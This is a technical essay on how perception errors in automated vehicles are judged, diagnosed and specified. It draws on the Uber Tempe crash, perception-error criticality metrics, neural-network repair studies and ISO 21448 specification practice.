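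Without that rule, the car would have hit her at about 28 km/h, according to a rough calculation that assumes braking at 7 m/s² from the moment it detected the coming collision. The calculation ignores the time the brakes need to build up force, and Uber's software also limited that build-up, so the real reduction in speed would have been smaller.

It is hard to say which element was insufficient. The software never classified the pedestrian correctly, but it detected an object throughout. A tracker that kept the earlier positions could have shown that object moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever its label. The rule for discarding positions, in turn, does no harm when the classification is stable. The NTSB attributes the failure to predict her path to the classification and the discarding rule together, along with a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.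 It is hard to call such crossings unforeseeable, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians doing this.

Detection scores would not have shown whether the car would stop, either. A score that ignores the class would count the pedestrian as detected for most of the 5.6 seconds, while one that requires the label "pedestrian" would count her as missed until the end. Either score would be the same for a car that produced the same labels but had a better tracker, and that car might have stopped.

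Uber's system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its system detected her as a collision risk only at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had first detected her, but the simulated car avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation is weak evidence of how the car would have performed that night, because the manufacturer ran it and assumed ideal sensors, but it shows that earlier detection does not necessarily make a vehicle safer.

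Uber changed several parts of the system before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian goal, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. Uber also lowered its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h, a cap like the one in the stopping-distance example. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Classification had also improved, so the simulation cannot show which of the changes would have been enough.

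The car's self-monitoring reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. In the terms of ISO 21448, the unstable classification looks like a performance insufficiency, and the missing goal, the discarded positions and the suppressed braking look like insufficiencies of specification. These terms apply only by analogy, because the standard is meant for series-production vehicles and this car was a prototype with a safety operator.

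The operator was also part of the system that was supposed to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The vehicle is the right level for deciding whether a perception weakness is a functional insufficiency, but explaining the death also requires examining the operator and the company.

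### Weighting errors by what they demand of the car

Full simulation of a vehicle is expensive, and developers compare detectors long before a finished vehicle exists. Several researchers have therefore looked for scores that give dangerous errors more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) computes a single score from an object's speed, orientation, distance and size and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) builds on that approach. It weights missed objects by how close a collision is and how severe it would be, and it also takes lane detection into account. It drops the older metric's tracking component on the grounds that detection is more crucial, which reduces the computation needed. As a result, it can't credit a tracker for bridging a gap in detection, and in the simulated braking case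 the tracker accounted for nine of the 16 misses that the car was predicted to absorb.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and take the highest value during the time the object goes undetected. For a stationary object at distance R, with closing speed v and reaction time t, the required deceleration is

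a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

The metric uses an assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds and classes a required deceleration of 4 m/s² or more as critical and above 6 m/s² as imminent. For the two cars with the 30-metre detector, the required deceleration is 3.7 m/s² at 50 km/h, which is below the critical threshold, and 7.8 m/s² at 70 km/h, which is imminent. The metric therefore distinguishes between the two cars, which recall cannot do.

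For a false detection, Kaul and colleagues calculate the speed the car would lose to needless braking by multiplying the average braking by the time the phantom object persists. One phantom in their data never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but it stayed ahead of the car for 19 seconds, so the total loss came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. Another metric is the sideways acceleration the car would need to steer around an object.

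They tested three perception systems on two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the critical thresholds. The results for cars in nuScenes show how much the weighting can change a comparison. An error here means one object that the system misses or invents, over however many frames:

| System | False objects | Total needless speed loss (m/s) | Missed objects | Total of peak braking demands (m/s²) |
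|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT reports fewer false objects than CenterPoint but would cause about 50% more needless braking, because its false objects last longer. BEVFusion, which uses cameras as well as lidar, is far better on false detections but the worst of the three on missed ones. Which is safest depends on whether the vehicle has another sensor that can detect the missed objects and on how readily its planner brakes. The ranking also changes across recordings. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint would cause more than twice as much needless braking as AB3DMOT. All three ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which doesn't mean the same thing for each detector, so another threshold might change the order again.

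The weakest point of these metrics is how they decide which objects could collide with the car. The standard test in Kaul and colleagues checks whether the car and the object could meet within five seconds if each may accelerate, brake or swerve within typical limits. It uses no map, so it includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated as critical were not in the vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. A stricter test, which projects a single path for each vehicle, reduces critical misses across all three systems from 2,946 to 47, but it can overlook collisions that would result from a later manoeuvre.

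Two reasonable tests give results that differ by a factor of more than 60. The share of dangerous errors therefore depends mostly on assumptions about where the vehicles will go, which is information the planner and the map would supply. Kaul and colleagues rightly recommend their metrics for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying a system. The figure of 65% to 93% needs the same caution. It supports the view that most perception errors require little of the car, but it does not estimate how many are safe to leave alone.

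### Insufficiencies inside the network

One serious objection to judging errors only at the level of the vehicle is that ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies in the implementation of individual electronic elements separately from insufficiencies in the specification of the vehicle's functionality. If a detector can have a functional insufficiency of its own, it seems odd to insist that only the vehicle can be judged.

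Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, go further and locate the insufficiency within the neural network, because the remedy depends on why the network failed. A network that misses a stop sign because of a sticker needs to become more robust, while one that misses it because the design is unfamiliar needs more varied data. The car fails to stop in both cases, so engineers who looked only at its behaviour could not tell which remedy it needed. Abrecht and colleagues also want a list of typical weaknesses that teams can reuse across projects, which would be impossible if every weakness were specific to one car.

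This is a good argument for looking inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network alone determines whether a weakness is dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues write that the effect of a wrong output depends on the situation and on how the error spreads through the system. They also assume that the system around the network stays fixed, and explain that a new type of sensor or a different way of combining sensors would "change the task or relevance of its components". Once the rest of the car is fixed, one can speak of the network's insufficiency without mentioning the car, just as an engineer can call a cable too weak when everyone knows which bridge it is for. Whether the cable's breaking load is too low still depends on the bridge.

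The two positions therefore concern different questions. The weakness may well be in the network, in which case engineers have to look there to repair it. Whether it counts as a functional insufficiency depends on what the vehicle does with the resulting errors. ISO's definitions allow for both positions.

### What "system level" can and cannot mean

Judging an error at system level can only mean judging it together with the rest of the vehicle and its operating conditions: speed, brakes, other sensors, tracker, planner and the scenarios that the operational design domain allows. At Level 2, this also includes the driver.

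Judging a perception error at the level of the vehicle takes more than testing complete vehicles. A dangerous sequence of misses may be so rare that a test fleet never encounters it, and a successful drive doesn't show how close the car came to its limit. In the simulated braking case, the 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one computer, which was manageable only because the model had already been used to find the worst moment for the misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more runs.

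Judging a perception error at the level of the vehicle doesn't excuse a supplier that delivers a poor detector and trusts the car maker to compensate. A supplier that doesn't know the final vehicle can still state its assumptions about speed, braking and the other sensors. ISO 21448 has a clause on elements developed out of context like this. The car maker then has to check whether its vehicle matches the assumptions.

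Judging errors at system level can also produce a criterion for the detector alone. In the simulated case, Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose to limit the probability that the detector misses the stationary vehicle in 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames. Testers can check this on recorded data without a car. But the criterion is valid only for the vehicle it was derived from. If a software update shortened the tracker's memory from nine frames to three, the calibrated model would allow ten consecutive misses instead of 16, and a detector that had been good enough might then have a functional insufficiency even though its weights had not changed.

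## Why the cause is hard to find inside a trained network

Suppose the tracker is required to keep tracking a pedestrian for nine frames after the last detection, but a programmer typed 3 instead of 9, and the car brakes late in a test. An engineer can trace the late braking to the tracker, find the line with the wrong number and correct it. If the tracker is fine and the detector missed the pedestrian for 24 frames, the engineer can trace the problem to the detector, but there is no line inside the detector to correct.

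### What fault localisation needs

Software engineers call this search fault localisation, and they can partly automate it. *FairFLRep* (2025) explains that a statement in a program becomes more suspicious the more failing tests execute it and the fewer passing tests do. For example, if 10 tests fail and 90 pass, a statement that runs in all 10 failing tests and only 2 passing ones is an obvious candidate, while one that runs in all 100 tests doesn't help locate the fault.

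The method works on ordinary programs because different tests run different parts of the program, and an engineer can compare a suspicious statement with what it is supposed to do. A network uses nearly all its weights for every image, so almost every weight is like a statement that runs in every test, and comparing tests can't single it out. An engineer also can't say that a weight of 0.137 should have been 0.2, because training adjusts all the weights jointly and gives no single weight a task. Developers choose the architecture and the data, but the network learns its own features. According to Abrecht and colleagues, people can neither interpret nor formally analyse most of these features.

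A pedestrian detector lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* estimates how each problem limits the use of ISO 26262 by counting how many of the standard's recommended methods still apply, with double weight for highly recommended ones. With a specification but no readable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. With a readable implementation but no specification, about half of each still apply.

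### Training data leave much of the behaviour open

Training data can also fail to settle how a network should behave. Take three training examples, where the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels 0, 1 and 2. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

g(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 3, however, f gives 3 and g gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Nothing in the data favours one function over the other.

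Many settings of a detector's millions of weights reproduce the training labels about equally well but give different outputs on images that the training set lacks. The National Academies write that safety therefore depends on assuming a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an output between their labels. An image of a pedestrian against a low sun may not lie between any training examples, in which case the assumption does not cover it.

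Abrecht and colleagues conclude that two networks can perform equally well and still have completely different insufficiencies. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related effect in software updates, where a new architecture trained on the same data can make fewer mistakes overall but make them on different images. When a network misses a pedestrian, part of the reason may be that nothing in the training data ruled out that mistake, but this explanation doesn't locate the cause in any particular part of the network.

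### The Bosch catalogue of safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues therefore look for causes mostly outside the network. They list fourteen "safety concerns", which they define as sources of functional insufficiencies in the network. They refined the list from nine concerns in an earlier paper after discussions with safety experts.

| Category | Safety concern | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
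| Open world | Limited specifiability of the ODD | No description of a junction covers every texture and every kind of light |
| Open world | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | Rare objects are missing from the data |
| Open world | Shift over time | Fashions, vehicles and ageing sensors change the images |
| Data preparation | Leakage | Training and test sets contain nearly identical images |
| Data preparation | Poor labels | Wrong labels distort both training and evaluation |
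| Data preparation | Bias | Wheelchair users are much rarer than walking pedestrians |
| Data preparation | Domain mismatch | Training images come from another camera or from a simulator |
| Network | Idiosyncrasies of training | A standard loss function ignores that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck |
| Network | Poor uncertainty estimates | A confidence of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right |
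| Network | Brittleness | A small change in the image changes the output |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot follow how an output comes about |
| Evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | The network learns something other than what its developers meant |
| Evaluation | Safety-agnostic evaluation | An average score gives near and distant objects equal weight |
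| Evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | The test set contains too few rare cases to measure |

The catalogue is more useful as a checklist than for diagnosing failures. Leakage between training and test data, for example, hides a weakness by making the test results look too good, but it doesn't cause the network to miss anyone. The concerns also overlap. Insufficient coverage, bias, brittleness or all three could cause a network to miss pedestrians against a low sun. And because the list comes from expert discussion, it doesn't show how often each concern causes a failure.

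Engineers still have to decide which concern applies, because the remedies differ. Besides a sticker or an unfamiliar design, the catalogue suggests other reasons why a network might miss a stop sign. If the annotators overlooked many partly hidden signs, someone has to correct the labels. If the training images came from a camera with different colour processing, the developers need recordings from the production camera. In all four cases, the output contains no stop sign, so engineers can't identify the cause from the output alone.

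Developers who guess the wrong cause can make the network worse. If they blame the sticker, a natural remedy is adversarial training, which adds deliberately manipulated images to the training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn that this may worsen performance on ordinary images or robustness against some other disturbances. If the real cause was an unfamiliar design, the developers may have accepted these losses without fixing the problem.

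An engineer can test some of these explanations without examining the network's internals, for instance by editing the sticker out of the image and running the detector again. If the detector now finds the sign, the sticker was at least part of the triggering condition. It is harder to establish why the sticker had this effect. The training set may have contained too few signs with stickers, or the network may react too strongly to small patterns of any kind.

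### Burton's causal model

Burton arranges such explanations in a chain that extends ISO's cause-and-effect model back one step, to whatever produced the insufficiency in the trained model. In the low-sun example, the cause might be a shortage of low-sun images, and the insufficiency might be that the detector relies too heavily on a clear outline. Burton calls the resulting output insufficiency an error. In this model, a failure occurs if later processing does not compensate for the error well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

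Burton divides the countermeasures in the same way. Design-time measures act on the causes, for instance by adding training images. Operation-time measures keep the remaining errors from becoming failures by checking plausibility, using redundant calculations or suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs. An operation-time measure can work even if nobody knows the cause. A car that also brakes for obstacles detected by radar may stop for a pedestrian the camera's detector missed, whether the labels, the data or the architecture caused the error.

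Engineers can work forward through the chain from a type of insufficiency to its possible effects, or backward from a failure in testing to its causes. They need the backward analysis after a missed pedestrian, and Burton lists the lack of explainability among the factors that can limit it. Engineers can therefore use the model to decide what to look for, but it includes no procedure for tracing an error to the insufficiency behind it.

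Confidence in a failure rate estimated from tests also depends on knowing which kinds of error occur and why. Burton argues that the pass rate from representative tests would give a good estimate of the failure rate if every input were equally likely to fail and the sample were large enough. Learned models, however, are more likely to fail on some inputs than on others.

### Experiments in finding and repairing faulty neurons

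Some researchers have nevertheless tried to locate weaknesses in the weights, with the best results on backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern and a false label to some training images, so that the network later outputs that label whenever the pattern appears. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare how much each neuron contributes to the output in the faulty network and in a clean one. They then search for better weights for the neurons with the largest differences.

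In one image classifier, editing the selected neurons cut the success rate of the attack by 99% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6%. Editing randomly chosen neurons cut the success rate by 0.5%. The gap was much smaller when the researchers tried to make another network treat ethnic groups more equally, with figures of 91% for the selected neurons and 36% for random ones. So some weaknesses seem to be concentrated in a few neurons, though others less so.

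A backdoor is an unusually favourable case, because someone has implanted a single association with a single trigger. The comparison also requires a clean network, and engineers whose detector performs poorly in low sun have no version without that weakness.

The results for ordinary mistakes are much weaker. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen repair methods on five image-classification tasks under the same conditions. Methods that retrain or adjust the whole model raised accuracy by an average of 0.17% relative to the original. Methods that change selected layers lowered it by 0.50%, and those that change selected neurons by 1.01%.

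Results for Arachne, one of the neuron-level methods, have been weaker on larger tasks. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, reported that Arachne reduced the most frequent type of confusion in a ten-class image classifier by 27.5%. Later tests by You and colleagues counted all mistakes, and Arachne corrected about 13% of them in an 8-layer network for handwritten digits, 5% in a 42-layer network and 0.3% in a 249-layer network with 1,000 classes.

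You et al. suspect that changing individual neurons disturbs their interplay with the others. A network's mistakes may also have many unrelated causes, so that no small group of neurons is responsible for them. All sixteen methods were designed for or implemented on image classification, so the study does not establish how they would perform on a pedestrian detector, which must also locate objects.

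A fault is easier to locate when it is in the training program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools on faults such as a wrong learning rate, an unsuitable loss function or a missing layer. The best average recall of the specialised tools was 0.31, and the best precision was 0.23. GPT-4, a general language model that is now several generations old, could read the program as text and reached a recall of 0.91. None of the study's sixteen fault types was a gap in the training images.

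When Kim and colleagues also accepted alternative changes that repaired a model equally well, the highest recall among the specialised tools rose to 0.61. If several changes can repair the same model, a repair may succeed somewhere other than where the problem arose.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. In its experiments, researchers used a technique to identify the layers carrying a particular fact, then tried to change the fact by editing various layers. The technique did not predict which layer was best to edit, apparently because an edit in one layer can override information in another. Likewise, in the backdoor experiments, the comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are a good place to intervene, but not that the weakness originated there.

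### Repairs that break something else

Developers can avoid the search for neurons by adding suitable images and training again. This may well improve the detector, but it can also make it miss people whom it used to find. Researchers call such a case a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate for N test images as

NFR = (number of images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

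Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians. After retraining, it finds 50 of the 100 it used to miss but misses 20 of the 900 it used to find. Recall rises from 90% to 93%, and the negative flip rate is 2%. If the 20 are people on crossings at night, the update may have made the car more dangerous even though recall improved.

The numbers can be much larger. You et al. tested a retraining method called Editable Training on a set of colour and grey images. Overall accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, but about 12% of all test images went from being classified correctly to being misclassified. A similar number must have changed in the other direction, so the nearly constant accuracy hid a substantial change in the classifier.

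Adding training data can also cause negative flips, where the updated model misclassifies inputs that the old model classified correctly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that the obvious procedure, training on the old and new data together, improves performance but leads to a high negative flip rate. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new classes. In extreme cases they affect images that the old model classified with high confidence, so an engineer can't assume that only borderline cases will change.

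*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Fujitsu's attempt to avoid negative flips altogether, using 10,186 images of cars collected for security applications. The method estimates each weight's influence from the signal that passes through it and from how strongly the error depends on it. It selects weights that score highly on both measures for the images the network gets wrong, and excludes those that also score highly on both for the images it gets right. It then searches for new values for the selected weights that correct the errors without causing new ones.

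Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. When they required that every image the network had handled correctly stay correct, in both the training and test data, very few repairs remained, sometimes one and sometimes none. Some runs left the weights almost unchanged. Errors on partly hidden cars were harder to repair without side effects than errors in the other group they tried, which they attribute to the many sizes and positions an obstruction can have.

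This is a small case study, and a carmaker may reasonably accept a few negative flips in exchange for many repairs. But engineers can't treat retraining like correcting one character in the tracker. After every update, they have to repeat tests on conditions that seemed unrelated to the problem.

### Finding the weakness in the inputs

Engineers may be able to find a weakness by using images, even when they cannot locate it in the weights. The National Academies call for explanation tools that show which image regions are responsible for an output, and for tests that alter the background or other details that should be irrelevant. If a classifier stops recognising bears when someone removes the snow from the picture, engineers have found a false association between bears and snow. They can then look for images of bears without snow and of dogs in snow.

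Data attribution aims to trace an output back to the training images that influenced it, roughly by estimating how the output would differ without them in the training set. This could help find images in which annotators labelled wheelchair users as bicycles. It is less suited to finding gaps in the data, such as a lack of pedestrians against a low sun, because it can only identify images that are in the training set.

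Automatic searches for groups of images that the network handles poorly are more promising for that purpose. HUDD, one of the methods that You and colleagues tested, records which internal areas of the network matter for each failed image and groups images with similar patterns. Developers then add images that resemble typical members of each group and retrain the network. HUDD's improvement in accuracy was among the top three on four of the five tasks, including a gain of about 5% on one of them. A person can examine the groups, but they come without names, so someone still has to recognise, for example, that the sun is low in all the pictures in one group.

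Such a search can also find weaknesses that don't exist. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in every condition and a team divides its test images into 100 groups of 20 pedestrians each, about four groups will have a recall of 75% or less by chance alone. Finding only 8 of 20 pedestrians in a low-sun group is far too extreme to be chance, but if the detector finds 15 of 20, the team should collect new images before drawing conclusions.

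Even when a network does perform worse on a group of images, the group's label may not identify the cause. If all the low-sun images come from one city, the problem may be the local street furniture rather than the sun. Engineers can check this by recording images with and without low sun in several cities, or by changing one factor at a time in a simulator.

Once engineers have identified the condition under which a detector fails, they often know enough to write a requirement, because a requirement on a detector concerns its inputs and required outputs. For example, testers can check the requirement "Find pedestrians when the sun is low and ahead of the car" without examining the network's weights, and data collectors can look for suitable images.

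The condition alone does not determine the remedy, but the learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training data, can narrow the choice. The National Academies note that a rising curve means more data will help. For example, if recall against a low sun climbs from 40% to 55% and then 68% as developers double and redouble the number of such images, they should collect more. If recall stays near 45%, the images may not contain enough information, and a better camera or an additional radar may help. The curve offers strong guidance but not proof, because poor labels or a network that is too small could also flatten it.

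Locating weaknesses in the inputs works only for conditions that people can describe and find again. If a weakness depends on an obscure combination of pixels, the inputs that trigger it may never form a recognisable group, and engineers can't write the condition into a requirement if they can't name it.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the open world

Nolte and colleagues think the debate blames machine learning too much. They respond to a remark by safety researcher Philip Koopman that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the usual development process in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then test against them. In their view, much of the difficulty comes from the open world, which would be a problem for any automated vehicle. Their example is a specification that leaves out pedestrians hidden behind parked cars, a gap that would be dangerous however developers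 built the software.

They do accept that some problems are specific to AI, including network opacity, large changes in output after small changes in input, and questions about labels and dataset coverage. But they think all software that operates in an open world needs a careful definition of what it may encounter. The Bosch catalogue partly supports this view. Abrecht and colleagues treat only the data and network categories as specific to deep learning, and six of the fourteen concerns fall outside those categories.

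Ordinary code can be hard to diagnose too. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) examined 488 faulty programs written by language models. Only 9% failed a user-visible test in a way that allowed the fault to be localised, mainly because the largest group passed every visible test. Where localisation was possible, edits at the suspected location did better than equally long edits at random locations by 11 cases to 1, although the advantage was not clear for any single model. Being able to read the code is of limited use when no test reveals a fault, and such tests are hard to write for a system that operates in an open world.

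The argument is convincing about unforeseen situations, but less so about finding the cause of a failure. For example, a hand-written detector that accepts only objects taller than 1.2 metres as pedestrians would miss a small child because its programmer did not think of children, which is a failure to anticipate the open world. Yet an engineer investigating the miss can read the rule, see why it excluded the child and predict who else the detector will miss. A network might miss the same child for reasons that nobody can determine by inspecting its weights.

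This comparison is somewhat artificial, because rules of that kind do not make a good pedestrian detector. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that developers turned to learning because perception is so hard to specify. The open world is therefore one reason why cars contain networks, and the two sources of difficulty can't be separated as neatly as Nolte and colleagues suggest. Their advice to analyse the driving task and its surroundings before choosing a technology still holds. That analysis can include conditions such as a low sun or a hidden pedestrian before anyone has trained a network.

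## What a description of the intended functionality contains

An intended-functionality description is the set of documents that set out where a vehicle drives, how it should behave there, what it must be able to do and what its developers assume. It includes statements that engineers can write before choosing a camera or training a network, such as that a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van. ISO 21448 has a clause on specification and design, and ISO calls the set of vehicle-level requirements for the intended functionality the "vehicle-level SOTIF strategy". However, Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* that the standard offers no guidance on how to specify the behaviour itself.

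### The parts, and what each fixes for perception

Nolte and colleagues borrow the parts from systems engineering, where engineers analyse the problem before they design a solution. The table applies them to a car that drives in a city:

| Part | Example | What it fixes for perception |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder needs | Traffic law gives pedestrians priority at marked crossings | The system must recognise crossings and people who want to use them |
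| Use case | Passing parked vehicles at up to 50 km/h | How far ahead the system must detect people |
| ODD | City streets with parking lanes, on clear days | Which object classes and which light the system must handle |
| Behaviour specification | Keep the lane and stop before the crossing | Which facts the planner needs in order to choose a manoeuvre |
| Behavioural competency | Respond to vulnerable road users | Which abilities need pass-fail criteria |
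| Assumptions | A person standing near a crossing wants to cross | What the system need not find out |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one accident per X kilometres | How rare dangerous errors must be |

Stakeholders are the people and institutions with an interest in the vehicle, and their needs can conflict. In an example from Salem and colleagues, passengers expect the car to stop for a pedestrian only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early to respect their right of way. Both expectations require the system to detect people in the car's path, but the pedestrians' expectation also requires it to recognise, from further away, that someone on the pavement is about to cross. Traffic law settles some of these conflicts, and in the European Union a vehicle's type approval depends on compliance with local traffic rules. Those rules differ between member states,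 so a description written for Germany may not be valid in France.

A use case covers a group of related scenarios. ISO allows a use case to include the maximum speed and deceleration, the desired behaviour, the system's boundaries, and assumptions about the surroundings and the people operating the system. Speed and deceleration determine the stopping distance and therefore how early the system must detect an object.

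The ODD determines what the car can encounter. Nolte and colleagues derive the class labels that perception needs partly from the things the car must interact with. If the ODD includes streets with parked cars and pedestrians, the training data need both classes. A class that nobody foresaw will be missing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many datasets lack this class, so a detector trained on them would generally report scooter riders as pedestrians. A planner that relied on this label might predict a walking pace for someone moving at the speed of a bicycle.

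It is also hard to decide how detailed an ODD should be. Abrecht and colleagues compare two descriptions of the same junction. The one for planning can leave out the colour and texture of objects, but the one for camera perception needs them, along with the light and the weather. Because the combinations are practically endless at the pixel level, Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the ODD to decide where and when to record data, and using the recordings to supply the unspecified details.

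An ODD doesn't state what the car has to do within it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) calls this a critical unresolved gap and derives 21 behavioural competencies for motorways, cities and hubs from a six-layer model of the ODD. The list is meant as an illustration for research and engineering discussions, not as a complete specification of any product.

Salem and colleagues define a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements on the manoeuvres a vehicle may perform under specified conditions. They use four manoeuvres for speed (start, stop, follow the desired speed, follow another vehicle) and three for sideways movement (keep the lane, change lane, pass). At a crossing, the car might go from "keep lane and follow desired speed" to "keep lane and stop", then start again. Each change of manoeuvre depends on something that perception must detect, such as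 a person at the kerb. Developers can write all this down before choosing any speeds or distances.

A behavioural competency is the ability to produce such behaviour, together with the performance required. One example, from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, is "respond to vulnerable road users". According to Nolte and colleagues, competencies help explain why a system can show the required behaviour, and are a starting point for breaking down vehicle-level safety measures into criteria for individual components.

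The acceptance criterion can come from accident statistics or from a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to be able to control. If a specified behaviour is too risky by this criterion, *Risk Management Core* (2023) proposes changing the behaviour specification itself, and calls such changes "behavioural safety requirements". Requiring a lower speed past parked cars would be one example, and it could also make the demands on the detector easier to meet.

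Assumptions deserve as much attention as requirements because they reduce what the perception system has to determine. If developers assume that everyone near a crossing wants to cross, the system needs to determine only where people are, not which way they are facing. The software in the Tempe crash was, in effect, built on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks. Uber's own test operators could easily have refuted that assumption if it had been written down.

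### The pedestrian behind the parked cars

Nolte and colleagues work through a hypothetical case from stakeholder needs to training data. The stakeholders need the car to obey traffic law and cause less risk overall than human drivers would in a comparable ODD. The ODD consists of straight city streets with one lane in each direction, parking lanes alongside, pedestrians, and stationary vehicles of various types. The car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian between two of them is about to step into its path.

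The analysis begins with the vehicle's behaviour, regardless of how the vehicle is built. The hazard is a possible injury to a vulnerable road user. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.

The next step is to find the functional insufficiency, which is that the car can't correctly predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians. Nolte and colleagues trace this to an insufficiency of specification. The ODD includes both pedestrians and parked vehicles, but nobody specified that vehicles create hidden areas that may contain people. Nolte and colleagues identify the presence of a pedestrian in such an area as the triggering condition.

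They propose that developers add hidden areas to the specification of the world model, the car's internal picture of its surroundings, and extend the competency to "responding to *occluded* vulnerable road users". If machine-learning models handle perception and decision-making, these remedies lead to a data requirement: "The dataset for training the ML model must contain labeled occluded areas."

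With the 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² deceleration used earlier, a car can stop within 15 metres from about 39 km/h and within 8 metres from about 26 km/h. The right speed therefore depends on the distance to the nearest place where someone could emerge. The perception system has to provide that distance even when no pedestrian is visible, which a detector that outputs only boxes around visible people cannot do, however high its recall.

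The choice of triggering condition is debatable. Under Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule, a condition can trigger an insufficiency only if it affects the system's input, and a completely hidden pedestrian does not change the camera image. On that view, the row of parked vehicles is the trigger, because the car drives past it too fast whether or not anyone is hidden there. The pedestrian only makes the behaviour harmful. Engineers can therefore look for the hazardous behaviour in any recording of the car passing parked vans, without needing one in which someone steps out.

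The data requirement is the weakest step in the chain. It doesn't specify how many hidden areas the dataset needs or where annotators should draw their edges. It also depends on the design. A developer with a lidar could calculate much of the hidden space geometrically, because the laser pulses don't reach behind the van, and might need no new labels for it. The developer would then address the same gap in the specification with ordinary code instead of training data. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that no comprehensive method yet connects such descriptions to the specific needs of AI components.

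### From a traffic rule to a manoeuvre

Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, by Salem and colleagues, is a more formal version of the upper part of this chain, from the law to the manoeuvre. It starts with norm behaviour, their term for the expectations that laws, society and ethics place on drivers in general, which may be vague or contradictory. Developers then resolve the conflicts and work out the target behaviour, which is what the vehicle should do in a particular scenario.

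The method stores the result in two ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and their relations that a program can use to draw conclusions. One describes the road and everyone on it. The other contains facts, manoeuvres and the legal sources behind them, and logical rules connect the two.

The example concerns section 26 of the German road traffic regulation, under which drivers must let pedestrians cross at a marked crossing if they foreseeably intend to. The law does not define "foreseeably intend". Salem and colleagues analyse it in the four steps that German lawyers use for a case, and they record their interpretation as an assumption: a person standing near the crossing intends to cross. The rules then form a chain:

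1. If the car has detected the road markings and the blue sign and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
3. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.

They applied the rules to two scenarios. In scenario A, the pedestrian stands right beside the crossing, and the program correctly derives that the car must stop. In scenario B, she stands on the pavement between the car and the crossing and is about to cross the road there. The written legal analysis counts her as near the crossing, but the formal version defines "near" as a particular cell in a grid of zones around the car, and she is in a different cell. The program therefore derives that the car should continue at its desired speed, which would lead to a collision.

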